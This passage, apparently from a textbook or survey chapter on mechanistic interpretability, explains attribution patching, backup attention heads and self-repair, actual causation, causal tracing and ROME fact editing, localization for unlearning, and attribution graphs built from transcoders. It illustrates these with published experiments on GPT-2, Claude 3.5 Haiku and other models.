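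The fly network is not a language model, and one of the two responses was weak in several versions, so some of its relative effects are unreliable. But the dependence on the type of intervention follows from the formula for the estimate, M′(a)δ, where δ is the difference between the current activation and its replacement.

### Screening or substitution

The evidence supports using attribution patching to decide which components to patch. If a component has a high estimate but no real effect, patching it once is enough to find the error. A component with a low estimate and a large effect is a bigger problem, because nobody will patch it. Kramár and colleagues therefore suggest patching random groups of the low-scoring components. Comparing the groups that include a given component with those that don't gives an upper limit, at a chosen level of confidence, on the largest effect that attribution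 patching missed. This assumes that the effects of patching several components roughly add up.

The estimates can adequately replace patching in some cases. On the task of naming a later year, the one-step correction left an error of only 0.6% for the top heads of Gemma-2-2B. But the errors of 40 to 50% on factual prompts came from similar models and the same method, so researchers have to make some exact patches to know whether the estimates are adequate in a given case. The published comparisons also stop at models with 32 billion parameters, well below the size of current frontier models. Exact patches directly measure the effect that the estimates approximate, though their results can vary with the choice of prompts.

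Even a complete and exact list of individual effects is not enough to identify a circuit. Dhawan ranked the fly network's connections by their true effects, kept the highest-ranked ones and set the rest to zero. The network had to give roughly the right direction and strength of motion on at least six of eight short films. This took a median of 320 of the 604 connections with the true ranking, and all of them with EAP's ranking. A search that added one connection at a time found no adequate set of up to 60 connections in any of the ten versions.

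When Dhawan replaced the discarded connections' signals with their averages over the film being tested, instead of zero, the same search found an adequate set in 16 of 20 cases, with a median of 4.5 connections. But only three of these sets contained any path from the light receptors to the output. The other 13 could not have carried information about the film, so the direction of motion must have come from the averages.

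## Backup components: when removing a cause changes nothing

Removing an important component may change very little, because the rest of the network can respond to the removal. This is one reason a list of individual effects may not identify a circuit. Researchers encountered this problem while working out how GPT-2 Small completes a sentence with the right name.

### A circuit with spare parts

In the indirect object identification (IOI) task from the last section, the correct continuation of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) generated such sentences from 15 templates and measured GPT-2 Small's logit for the correct name minus its logit for the repeated name. The difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of sentences.

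They worked backwards from the output, patching the connections into each group of heads, and found a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some of these heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others carry this information to the last position, where it makes the "name movers" attend less to "John". The three name movers (heads 6 and 9 in layer 9, and head 0 in layer 10) attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Two "negative name movers" also attend to names but lower their logits.

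To check for further copies, Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once by replacing their outputs with averages over similar sentences about three unrelated people. The logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads were now writing the right name. Wang and colleagues called the eight heads with the largest direct influence "backup name movers".

A proposed circuit can seem adequate without these backups. A simplified circuit with neither backups nor negative name movers came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while Wang and colleagues' own 26-head circuit missed it by 0.46. They therefore added a completeness test, which checks whether the circuit and the model still agree after the same components are removed from both. The simplified circuit fails because it stops working without its name movers, while the model keeps working. The 26-head circuit did well when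 they removed random sets of heads or whole groups, but they also used a targeted search to find sets whose removal made it differ from the model by up to 3.09.

### Direct logit attribution

The 5% result was surprising because the name movers write strongly towards the right answer, as measured by direct logit attribution. The final vector in the residual stream is the sum of all the components' outputs, r = C₁ + … + Cₙ. Layer normalisation (LayerNorm) divides this vector by a measure of its size, S, and the model then takes the dot product with a fixed vector wₜ to get the logit of token t. Component i therefore contributes (wₜ · Cᵢ)/S, and these contributions sum to the logit, apart from a constant.

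For a difference between two logits, wₜ becomes the difference between the two tokens' vectors. If this vector is (2, −1), a head writes (1.5, 1), and S is 2, then the head contributes (3 − 1)/2 = 1 to the logit difference.

This score has a definite causal meaning. As McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) show in *The Hydra Effect*, it corresponds to the direct effect of removing the component's output, with S and all other components' outputs held fixed. An ordinary ablation measures the total effect, because later components recompute their outputs. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the gap between the two:

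self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE,

where ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's own direct contribution. If a head contributed 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

### How much later components restore

McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 factual prompts, replacing each layer's output with its outputs on other prompts. After they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer, which they named the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers that normally lower the logit of the top answer also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where these two responses were strongest, together they restored about 70% of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had suspected that backups come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. But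 this Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general explanation.

Rushing and Nanda ablated individual attention heads on ordinary text in several model families. For many heads in the later layers, the components that followed partly compensated for the loss. The degree of compensation varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the prediction even improved. They identified two mechanisms behind this compensation.

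LayerNorm is one reason that removing a head can change the output by less than the head's direct effect. Removing a head usually makes the final vector smaller, so dividing by its size enlarges everything that remains. Suppose the logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and the rescaling enlarges the rest by a factor of 1.02. The new logit is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, a loss of 0.31 instead of 0.5, although no other component has changed its output. By a rough estimate, this rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect.

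The other mechanism involves neurons that partly cancel what earlier components write. If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7x in response, the net contribution is 0.3x. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. In Llama-7B, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect on over 40% of the tokens where that effect was largest.

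When the name movers stop promoting the right name on IOI, the backup heads attend to it more, and the two negative name movers attend to it less and so suppress it less. Both changes contribute to self-repair, and *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the repair to the negative name movers.

### Dormant backups and standing counterweights

In 2026, two groups proposed different accounts of these responses. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) treat the backups as components that matter only after others fail. They measured the effect of ablating each head with the name movers in place and again with them removed, then ranked the heads by how much the effect grew. Removing the three name movers changed the logit difference by only 0.28 from its original 2.57. Removing them together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual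 effects.

The ranking placed a known backup above another head with a probability of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best score computed on the intact model. This comparison favours the new method, because Wang and colleagues had chosen the eight backups by their influence after the same ablation. A more informative test removed the name movers and held the selected heads at their original outputs so that they could not respond, and the logit difference dropped sharply. Gong and colleagues also completed circuits in eight other models with heads found this way, and the resulting circuits worked better than those with random additions of the same size.

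Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true and found one or two neurons in each that carried over half of the effect on the answer. They then set these neurons to various strengths λ, where 1 is the normal activation, −1 is the activation on a matching statement with the opposite answer, and 0 is halfway between. For most of the later units they tested, the contribution E to the right answer followed a straight line,

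E = a + γλ.

Of 81 such units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative, so those units contributed more as the original signal weakened. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at two intermediate strengths reasonably well. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could affect followed the same linear pattern, all with negative slopes.

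Ahmad and colleagues call these units counterweights and conclude that ablation releases an opposition that was already there. They did observe such opposition in the intact models, but a negative slope alone does not imply it. For example, a unit with a = 1 and γ = −1 follows the law, but it contributes 0 at normal strength and 1 at λ = 0, so it is also a completely dormant backup. The straight line is therefore evidence against a sudden switch but does not rule out backups. The evidence for the line also comes mainly from one true-or-false task and from units chosen because they promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false".

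They found that LayerNorm explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The figures need not conflict, because removing a signal shrinks the final vector, while replacing it with its opposite may not. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports that compensation in that image model depended on what the removed block had computed, which supports the view that self-repair is more than a reaction to the size of a disturbance.

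Some cancellation happens without any ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. The correction grew when they strengthened the previous layer's contribution. GPT-2 showed no such pattern, so this correction does not explain the backup name movers.

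### Overdetermination and pre-emption

Philosophers identified causes that a removal test misses long before researchers began ablating neural networks. In overdetermination, several causes act at once, and each alone would have been enough to produce the effect. In pre-emption, one cause produces the effect and thereby prevents another from doing so. Halpern's *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) retells a standard example of pre-emption, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first. Her throw shatters the bottle, but if she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered it.

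The simplest overdetermined network has two units and the output y = min(1, h1 + h2). Both units are active in the original run, shown in the top row.

| h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing either unit alone does nothing, but removing both eliminates the output. Gradients also miss the units, since both gradients are zero at the original values. Shapley values with a baseline of zero give each unit ½, because they include cases where the other unit is absent. Patching normal values into a disrupted run also finds both units, as in the first section's circuit that needed only one of its two components. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves more generally that patching disrupted values into a normal run, the only direction most circuit searches use, cannot recover every branch of an OR gate such as this one,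 and that patching normal values into a disrupted run cannot recover every branch of an AND gate.

In the pre-emption example, the output rule is the same, but h2 = 1 − h1. In the original run, h1 is 1, h2 is 0 and y is 1. Setting h1 to 0 raises h2 to 1, and y does not change.

In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) classifies backup heads and the Hydra effect as pre-emption and argues that single ablations will systematically miss redundant causes. Mueller says an ablation would detect the first cause but miss the backup. In the example just given, it misses both. It can detect the first cause only if the backup does not fully compensate, which is usually the case for measured backups. Mueller also concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, where the effects of several components more often add up. A neuron that only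 stops opposing the answer is an example of neither pre-emption nor overdetermination, because it was never a potential source of the answer.

### Actual causes

Deciding what caused a particular event is the problem of actual causation. Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, define X = x as an actual cause of an outcome under three conditions:

1. Both X = x and the outcome occurred.
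2. There is a way of setting some other variables so that changing X would change the outcome. With X kept at x, the outcome must persist when any of those variables take their new values, even if any of the remaining variables are held at their original values.
3. No part of X is superfluous.

If h2 is set to 0 in the overdetermined network, y is 1 when h1 is 1 and 0 when h1 is 0. With h1 at 1, y is 1 for either value of h2. So h1 is a cause, and by symmetry so is h2. In the pre-emption network, removing h1 while holding h2 at its original value of 0 changes y from 1 to 0, so h1 is a cause. But h2 = 0 is not a cause, because raising h2 would leave y at 1.

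Holding h2 at its original value is the same kind of experiment as direct logit attribution, which removes one component's output and keeps all the others fixed. If the name movers' direct contribution is large enough to determine whether the model answers "Mary" or "John", they are causes of the answer on this account, even though the model can still produce that answer without them.

This result depends on which variables the model of the situation contains. If it records only who threw and whether the bottle broke, Billy's throw also counts as a cause, because we may suppose that Suzy did not throw. Adding variables for whose rock hit the bottle solves this problem. If Suzy does not throw and Billy's rock is kept at its actual value, a miss, the bottle stays intact, so Billy's throw fails the second condition. In a network, what counts as a cause may also depend on whether the variables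 are layers, heads or neurons.

The definition has also needed revision. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, argued that the equations alone are not enough and added information about what normally happens. The 2015 version lets us hold other variables only at their original values. Under that rule, neither h1 nor h2 is a cause in the overdetermined network, because removing one while the other is held at 1 doesn't change the output. The pair is the cause, and each unit is "part of" it. Halpern writes that he knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one.

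In practice, researchers have to search for the right variables to hold fixed. GPT-2 Small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples, and redundant groups can be larger. The definition also covers only whether something is a cause in a single run, while most circuit research needs to measure the size of an effect over many prompts.

### Chains that do not reach the output

Mueller also argues that causal dependence is not always transitive. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who survives by ducking. The hiker ducked because of the boulder, but would also have survived if the boulder had never moved. Similarly, component A can affect B, and B can affect the output, while A has no total effect on the output because another route cancels its influence. Mueller expects this to be common in neural networks, where many routes connect any two components. An arrow from A to B in a circuit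 diagram therefore supports a claim only about those two components.

But discarding every component without an effect on the output can leave the circuit unexplained. In a circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia-70M, a feature for "the next item" appeared in layer 3 with no inputs. Mueller repeated the search with that feature's activation as the target instead of the model's output. The new graph contained features for individual numbers, then for sequences of numbers, and then for increasing sequences. It also contained features for numbered citations, which may reflect only the texts used. This is a single example with hand-labelled features.

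### What a single ablation can refute

Suppose a researcher ablates one head and the output does not change. This result refutes some claims about the head and leaves others open, for the prompts and replacement value used.

| Claim about the head | Refuted? |
|---|---|
| The output depends on it when the rest of the model can respond | Yes |
| Disabling it is enough to stop the behaviour | Yes |
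| It is the model's only means of producing the answer | Yes |
| It contributed directly to the answer in the original run | No |
| It could produce the answer without the backups | No |
| It is one of several redundant causes | No |

The researcher can test the claim about the original run by removing the head while holding later components at their original outputs. They can test whether the head is enough without the backups by disabling the backups and restoring only that head's original output in a run that lacks the behaviour. Testing for redundancy requires removing heads together, and a negative result rules out only the combinations tried. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can match an irrelevant component in its activation, its gradient and the effect of ablating it alone, so the researcher cannot reliably choose which combinations to try using any score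 built from these three measurements.

If ablating a head changes the output, the head is relevant under that replacement. But the size of the change is a poor measure of the head's normal contribution, because self-repair may have hidden most of it. Rushing and Nanda point out that circuit searches can tolerate some of this error, since a few components usually matter far more than the rest and still have a measurable effect when repair is partial. The errors are more serious for borderline components and for narrow tasks such as IOI, where repair can be nearly complete.

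## Where a fact is stored and where it can be edited

GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 Small, completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". Suppose patching shows that the information needed for this answer passes through a few middle layers. Someone who wants the model to answer "Paris" instead would naturally edit those layers. This reasoning led to a widely used family of editing methods. The edits work, but later experiments suggest that this isn't because the editor found where the fact was stored.

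### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to find where a model recalls a fact. It takes three runs of the same prompt:

1. In the clean run, store every activation and record the probability of the right answer.
2. In the corrupted run, add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, here "The Space Needle". The noise has three times the standard deviation of ordinary token vectors, so the model largely loses track of the subject and the probability falls.
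3. In the restored run, keep the noise but set one activation, at one token and layer, to its clean value.

The tracing effect is the probability in the third run minus the probability in the second. Repeating the third run for every token and layer shows where clean information is enough to restore the answer.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered GPT-2 XL's probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring it in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had a strong effect, but that is where the model produces its answer. At the subject's last token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

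Meng and colleagues then restored the stream while holding the MLP outputs at that token to their corrupted values. The lowest layers lost their effect, so restoring them had worked through the MLPs above. Holding the attention outputs fixed instead did not remove the effect.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" concluded that MLPs in the middle layers take in a representation of the subject and add properties the model has memorised about it. Attention later copies these properties to the end of the prompt. The paper also conjectured that any one of these MLPs could store any fact equally well.

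### Writing a new fact into one layer

To test this account, Meng and colleagues built ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes one weight matrix in one MLP. An MLP's first matrix determines how active each neuron is, and its second matrix, W, turns those activations into the layer's output. ROME treats W as a memory that maps a key vector k to a value vector Wk.

The key k* for the Space Needle is the average of the neurons' activations at the subject's last token, over several texts that end with its name. The new value v* comes from gradient descent, which searches for an MLP output that makes "Paris" the likely answer without much changing how the model completes "The Space Needle is a". ROME then replaces W with

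Ŵ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*),

where C describes how keys vary in ordinary text. Multiplying Ŵ by k* gives exactly v*, and of all the matrices that do this, Ŵ disturbs the other stored pairs least.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false statements from CounterFact, a dataset they built for this purpose. After the edit, GPT-2 XL always gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one, and did so for 96.4% of paraphrased prompts. On prompts about similar subjects, which the edit should not affect, the true answer remained more probable in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. Edits worked best at the subject's last token and in the middle layers, as the tracing had suggested. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that the MLPs in those layers store the facts.

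### Testing the link fact by fact

That confirmation compares two averages. Tracing effects and edit success can both peak in the middle layers on average even if tracing any given fact doesn't help predict where to edit it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) therefore compared the two for individual facts. They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, completes correctly, then traced each fact and edited it with ROME at nine layers. Many facts had their largest tracing effects outside layers 4 to 9, the layers that editing methods usually change.

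The rewrite score measures an edit's success as the rise in the new answer's probability divided by the largest possible rise. An edit that raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.95 scores 0.93/0.98, or about 95%. The average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. At layer 6, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and its rewrite score was −0.13, and in most layers it was close to zero. If ROME worked by overwriting a fact where the model stores it, edits at layer 6 should have succeeded best for the facts with the largest tracing effects there. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

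These percentages exaggerate the contrast somewhat. Almost every edit outside the last layer succeeds, so most of the 94.7% must come from the difference between the last layer and the others, which leaves little variance for tracing to explain. But the result was similar when Hase and colleagues scored the edits on paraphrased prompts. The choice of layer then explained only 27.9% of the variance, and tracing added just 2.4 points even though much more variance was left to explain. Tracing also failed to predict success for the 74 facts whose effects were concentrated in a few layers. The finding held for GPT-2 XL, for a second dataset, and when Hase and colleagues located facts by setting activations to zero.

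Inserting a falsehood may be the wrong task to compare with tracing, so Hase and colleagues tried four others. They edited the model with ROME, with its successor MEMIT, which spreads the edit over several layers, and by fine-tuning either one layer or five. The table uses the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in" and gives the largest increase in explained variance that adding the tracing effect produced with any of the four editing methods.

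| Task | Goal of the edit | Added by tracing (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Original task | Make "Sweden" more likely | 0.2 |
| Tracing reversal | Make the answer from the corrupted run more likely | 1.5 |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less likely | 0.3 |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 1.1 |
| Fact forcing | Make "Spain" more likely while the subject is noised | 3.2 |

Fact forcing has no practical use, but it is the only one of these tasks with the same noisy input as causal tracing. Fact amplification has the same goal without the noise and shows a weaker link, so Hase and colleagues attribute the difference to the noise. This makes sense because the edit in fact forcing has to supply information about the subject that the noise removed, just as a restored activation does. But the link was still weak and appeared mainly with fine-tuning, while with ROME, tracing added only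 0.3 points.

### Passing through a place and changing it

Restoring an activation tests what information passes through a place in the network, while editing a weight tests whether some change there is enough to produce a new output. The results of these tests can differ even in a very simple network. Suppose three layers each add a number to the score for "Seattle" minus the score for "Paris", and the model gives whichever answer has the higher score.

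| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Corrupted run | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 2 restored | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Layer 1 edited | −8 | 5 | 0 | −3 |
| Layer 3 edited | 0 | 5 | −8 | −3 |

Tracing correctly identifies layer 2, since restoring layer 1 or layer 3 recovers nothing. But editing either of those layers changes the answer to "Paris" just as well, by outweighing what layer 2 adds.

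The two experiments also use different kinds of activation values. Tracing compares an activation's clean value with its corrupted value, both of which the model computed itself. ROME searches all possible vectors for one that gives the desired answer, and the model may never produce anything like that vector on its own. A component that normally carries no information about the Space Needle can still have a large effect on the answer when someone sets it to a suitable value.

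Hase and colleagues offer a similar explanation: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." This is close to Meng and colleagues' conjecture that any middle MLP could store the fact. But if that conjecture is right, a successful edit at the traced layer is not good evidence that the fact was stored there, because an edit elsewhere would have succeeded too.

None of this shows that causal tracing is wrong about what it measures. Hase and colleagues argue that it gives insight into how information about the subject reaches the output, and they note that ROME works better at the subject's last token than at other tokens. But causal tracing tests activations, and a restored activation may contain a fact that the weights of an earlier layer supplied, so finding a fact in an activation does not by itself locate it in the weights.

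Later work supports this defence. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that fill in masked words in any order, using the text on both sides. Causal tracing pointed to early and middle MLPs at the subject's last token, as it had in ordinary language models. Two other methods, a gradient score and setting MLP outputs to zero, ranked the layers in nearly the same order, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.98. In one model, LLaDA, the average success of edits at each layer also correlated closely with the tracing effect (0.98). In the other, Dream, the two diverged after the early and middle layers. So even when several methods agree on where a model recalls facts, anyone editing it still has to test different layers to find the best one.

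### Successful edits at random places

Many researchers argue in the other direction. They edit a component that they think is responsible for some behaviour and take the resulting change as evidence that they chose correctly. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, show how weak this evidence can be. They used Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads, and TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions.

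They began with an existing method that trains a probe on each head to distinguish true answers from false ones. The method selects the 16 heads with the most accurate probes and adds a fixed vector to each head's output, pointing from the head's average activation on false answers to its average on true ones. This improved the model's answers on a combined measure of truthfulness and informativeness. Applying the same procedure to 16 random heads improved them much less, and the difference was significant over 16 random selections (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). By the usual standards, this is good evidence that the selected heads encode truthfulness.

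But the probes and the vectors come from the same activations, so a head with a poor probe will probably also get a poor vector. Wang and Veitch therefore used training to find the best edit they could for each set of heads. Editing the 16 selected heads this way worked about as well as fine-tuning across all the heads, and editing the 16 random heads often did too. They then edited 24 random heads one at a time. Five of them matched fine-tuning, though none had an accurate probe.

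The other 19 heads did not, so the choice of head still matters. But a successful edit does not show that the edited head has a special role. A researcher who had tried only one of those five heads would have seen a perfect result and might have concluded that truthfulness was located there. Each of the five heads can be a cause of truthful answers in the interventionist sense, since some intervention on it changes those answers. This does not establish whether the head's normal activity makes the unedited model more or less truthful, and one proposal is that such edits work by opening a path that the model does not normally use. The selected heads did keep a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, and the study covers only one behaviour in one model.

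### Whether location helps an editor

The choice of layer matters when inserting a fact, but the best layer seems to depend more on the model than on the fact. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) edited facts at every layer of three models and compared the best layer for each fact with the best single layer for a whole dataset. The single layer was usually almost as good. For LLaMA2-7B on one dataset, rewrite accuracy was 96.9% with the best layer for each fact and 96.7% with the single layer. The largest gaps, on a dataset of biographies, were six to eight points.

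Editing a layer chosen by average tracing effects worked better than editing a random layer, so tracing gives some guidance about the model as a whole. A gradient method usually worked better still. For each layer, it computes the gradients of the model's loss on the old and the new answer with respect to that layer's weights, takes their dot product, and sums the results over many facts. This method may do better because its gradients measure the effects of changing weights, which is what editing involves, while tracing measures the effects of restoring activations.

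Location may matter more for unlearning, which aims to remove information from a trained model while keeping the rest of its knowledge. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue that whether it matters depends on how one looks for the information. They fine-tuned three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to change which sport the models associate with each of 16 or 64 athletes, and restricted the fine-tuning to different sets of components. They chose one set by causal tracing. Another was the MLP layers that seem to look up an athlete's sport, which they identified by where probes for the sport suddenly became accurate.

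Guo and colleagues then retrained each edited model on the true sports of half the athletes and tested it on the other half. Up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten facts came back when the edits had targeted components found by causal tracing, compared with about 20% when they had targeted the lookup layers. After the tracing-based edits, probes could still read the original sport from early layers almost perfectly. Guo and colleagues think that methods based on effects on the output tend to select components that turn a fact into an answer, so editing those components leaves the fact itself available. Editing the lookup layers had a much smaller advantage when the task was to change the sport of every basketball, baseball or football player at once.

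A stricter test needs a model in which the researcher knows where the information is stored. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) trained facts about fictitious authors into a random 10% of the output vectors of a model's MLP neurons, with all other weights frozen. They then applied four unlearning methods to either that 10% or a different random 10%. Targeting the true location did not reliably improve the trade-off between forgetting these facts and keeping others in either of two models (every p-value was above 0.3). The wrong region also did about as well as the right one when they trained the MLPs to imitate those of a model that had never seen the facts.

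In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about the value of knowing where a fact is stored. They planted the personal details of invented people in known weights of models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They measured how well an unlearning method targeted those weights by the probability that a weight storing the details would get a higher score for how it had changed than a weight that did not. Guessing gives 0.5. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best of three existing methods reached only 0.515, although it suppressed the addresses well. A simple method given the true location reached 0.915 and suppressed them slightly better. When the models were then attacked by training them further on other people's details, the model edited with this simple method also leaked the fewest addresses. For numerical details such as phone numbers,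 the best existing method resisted the attack equally well.

The two results may be compatible. Lee and colleagues tested the models' knowledge immediately after unlearning, and a change in many places may be enough to suppress an answer. Preventing the answer from coming back may require changing the weights that store it, which would also fit the results for athletes. But Boglioni and colleagues compared their informed method with different algorithms, not with the same algorithm restricted to the wrong weights, so something other than the location may have made it more robust. Both groups also artificially confined the information to chosen weights, and ordinary training may spread it more widely.

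The overlap between the unwanted knowledge and everything else also seems to matter. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, trained six small language models on Wikipedia in ways that separated biology from other subjects to different degrees, then made all six forget biology. Under two unlearning methods, the models with the greatest separation lost about a quarter as much other knowledge as the model with the least separation, for the same amount of forgetting. Under a third method, they lost about three quarters as much. The unlearning methods had no information about where the biology knowledge was stored. The training may also have changed other properties of the models, so the experiment does not completely isolate the effect of overlap.

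## Attribution graphs of language models

Causal tracing can show that information about the Space Needle passes through certain layers, but not what those layers compute from it. An attribution graph is meant to show that computation by breaking one answer into labelled steps, such as "Dallas", "Texas" and "say Austin", with a number on each arrow between them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the best-known version of the method in March 2025. The arrows describe a second, more interpretable model that imitates the original model, so researchers have to test each graph on the original.

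### Imitating the MLP layers

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a network, but not how an MLP layer turned its input into its output. A transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) used transcoders to trace circuits through the MLP layers of small language models, including the circuit GPT-2 Small uses to complete a date range with a later year.

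Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that MLP layer and every later one. If xˡ is the residual stream at layer l, the feature activations are

aˡ = JumpReLU(W_enc xˡ),

where JumpReLU keeps numbers above a threshold and sets the rest to zero. The predicted output of an MLP layer is the sum of the contributions from all features at that layer and earlier ones. Training reduces the squared error of these predictions and penalises active features.

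The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024, had 30 million, with 235 active per token. Ameisen and colleagues label a feature mainly by reading texts in which it is active. These labels can be wrong even for simple features. The researchers first concluded from such texts that one feature meant "the sum ends in 5", but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9.

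Substituting the transcoder for all the MLP layers gives a replacement model. The replacement for the 18-layer model predicted the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so easy cases did not inflate the figure.

### Exact edges for one prompt

A replacement model whose output differs from the original model's half the time cannot explain the original's answers. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. They add back the difference between the true MLP outputs y and the predicted outputs ŷ as constants, called error nodes, and freeze the attention patterns and LayerNorm denominators at their values on that prompt. Every activation and output then matches the original exactly. This match is no evidence that the features are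 right, because y = ŷ + (y − ŷ) for any prediction ŷ. A transcoder with random weights would match just as well, but the error nodes would account for nearly all of the match.

The freezing makes the direct effects between features linear. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

A = aₛ × w,

where aₛ is the source's activation and w is the effect of one unit of s on the target's input, summed over all routes that pass through no other feature. The target's input, before JumpReLU, is exactly the sum of its incoming edges. For example, suppose "say Austin" receives 4 × 0.5 = 2 from "Texas", 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 from "say a capital" and 0.3 from an error node, for a total of 3.5. Halving the activity of "Texas" lowers this total by exactly 1 in the local replacement model. Attribution patching would only estimate such a change.

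In the original model, the same change could also redirect attention, alter the normalisation and change the transcoder's error, which is constant only in the local replacement model. An edge is therefore exact for the local replacement model but only a hypothesis about the original. The two models match on the unmodified prompt by construction, so testing whether they work the same way requires an intervention.

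Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which to keep, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge and rescale the inputs to each node so that they sum to 1. In the example, "Texas" provides 2/3.5, or 57%, of the input to "say Austin". If "say Austin" provides half of the input to the logit for "Austin", this path contributes 0.57 × 0.5 ≈ 0.29 to the influence of "Texas" on the answer. A node's total influence is the sum over all such paths. Typically, a tenth of the nodes account for about 80% of the influence. Researchers keep these nodes and then group similar features by hand into "supernodes".

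This calculation ignores signs, so influence is not the same as total effect. A feature that raises the answer's logit by one route and lowers it equally by another has a large influence, even though removing it would not change the logit.

### Replacing Texas with California

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might first infer that the state is Texas, or it might have memorised that Dallas goes with Austin. The graph for this prompt in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) contains both shortcuts and a two-step route, in which "Dallas" activates "Texas", and "Texas" and "say a capital" together promote "say Austin".

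They tested the graph by inhibiting groups of features in the original model, setting them to negative multiples of their normal activations. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" but hardly affected "Texas". Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model continue with words that were not capitals.

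For a more specific test, they traced the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a group of features for California. When they inhibited the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not produce this answer, so the later steps must be able to use whichever state these features represent. The result does not show how much of the original answer came through the two-step route and how much through the shortcuts. Some swaps with places that are not US states needed stronger activations, which Lindsey and colleagues take as a sign that those features fit the circuit less naturally.

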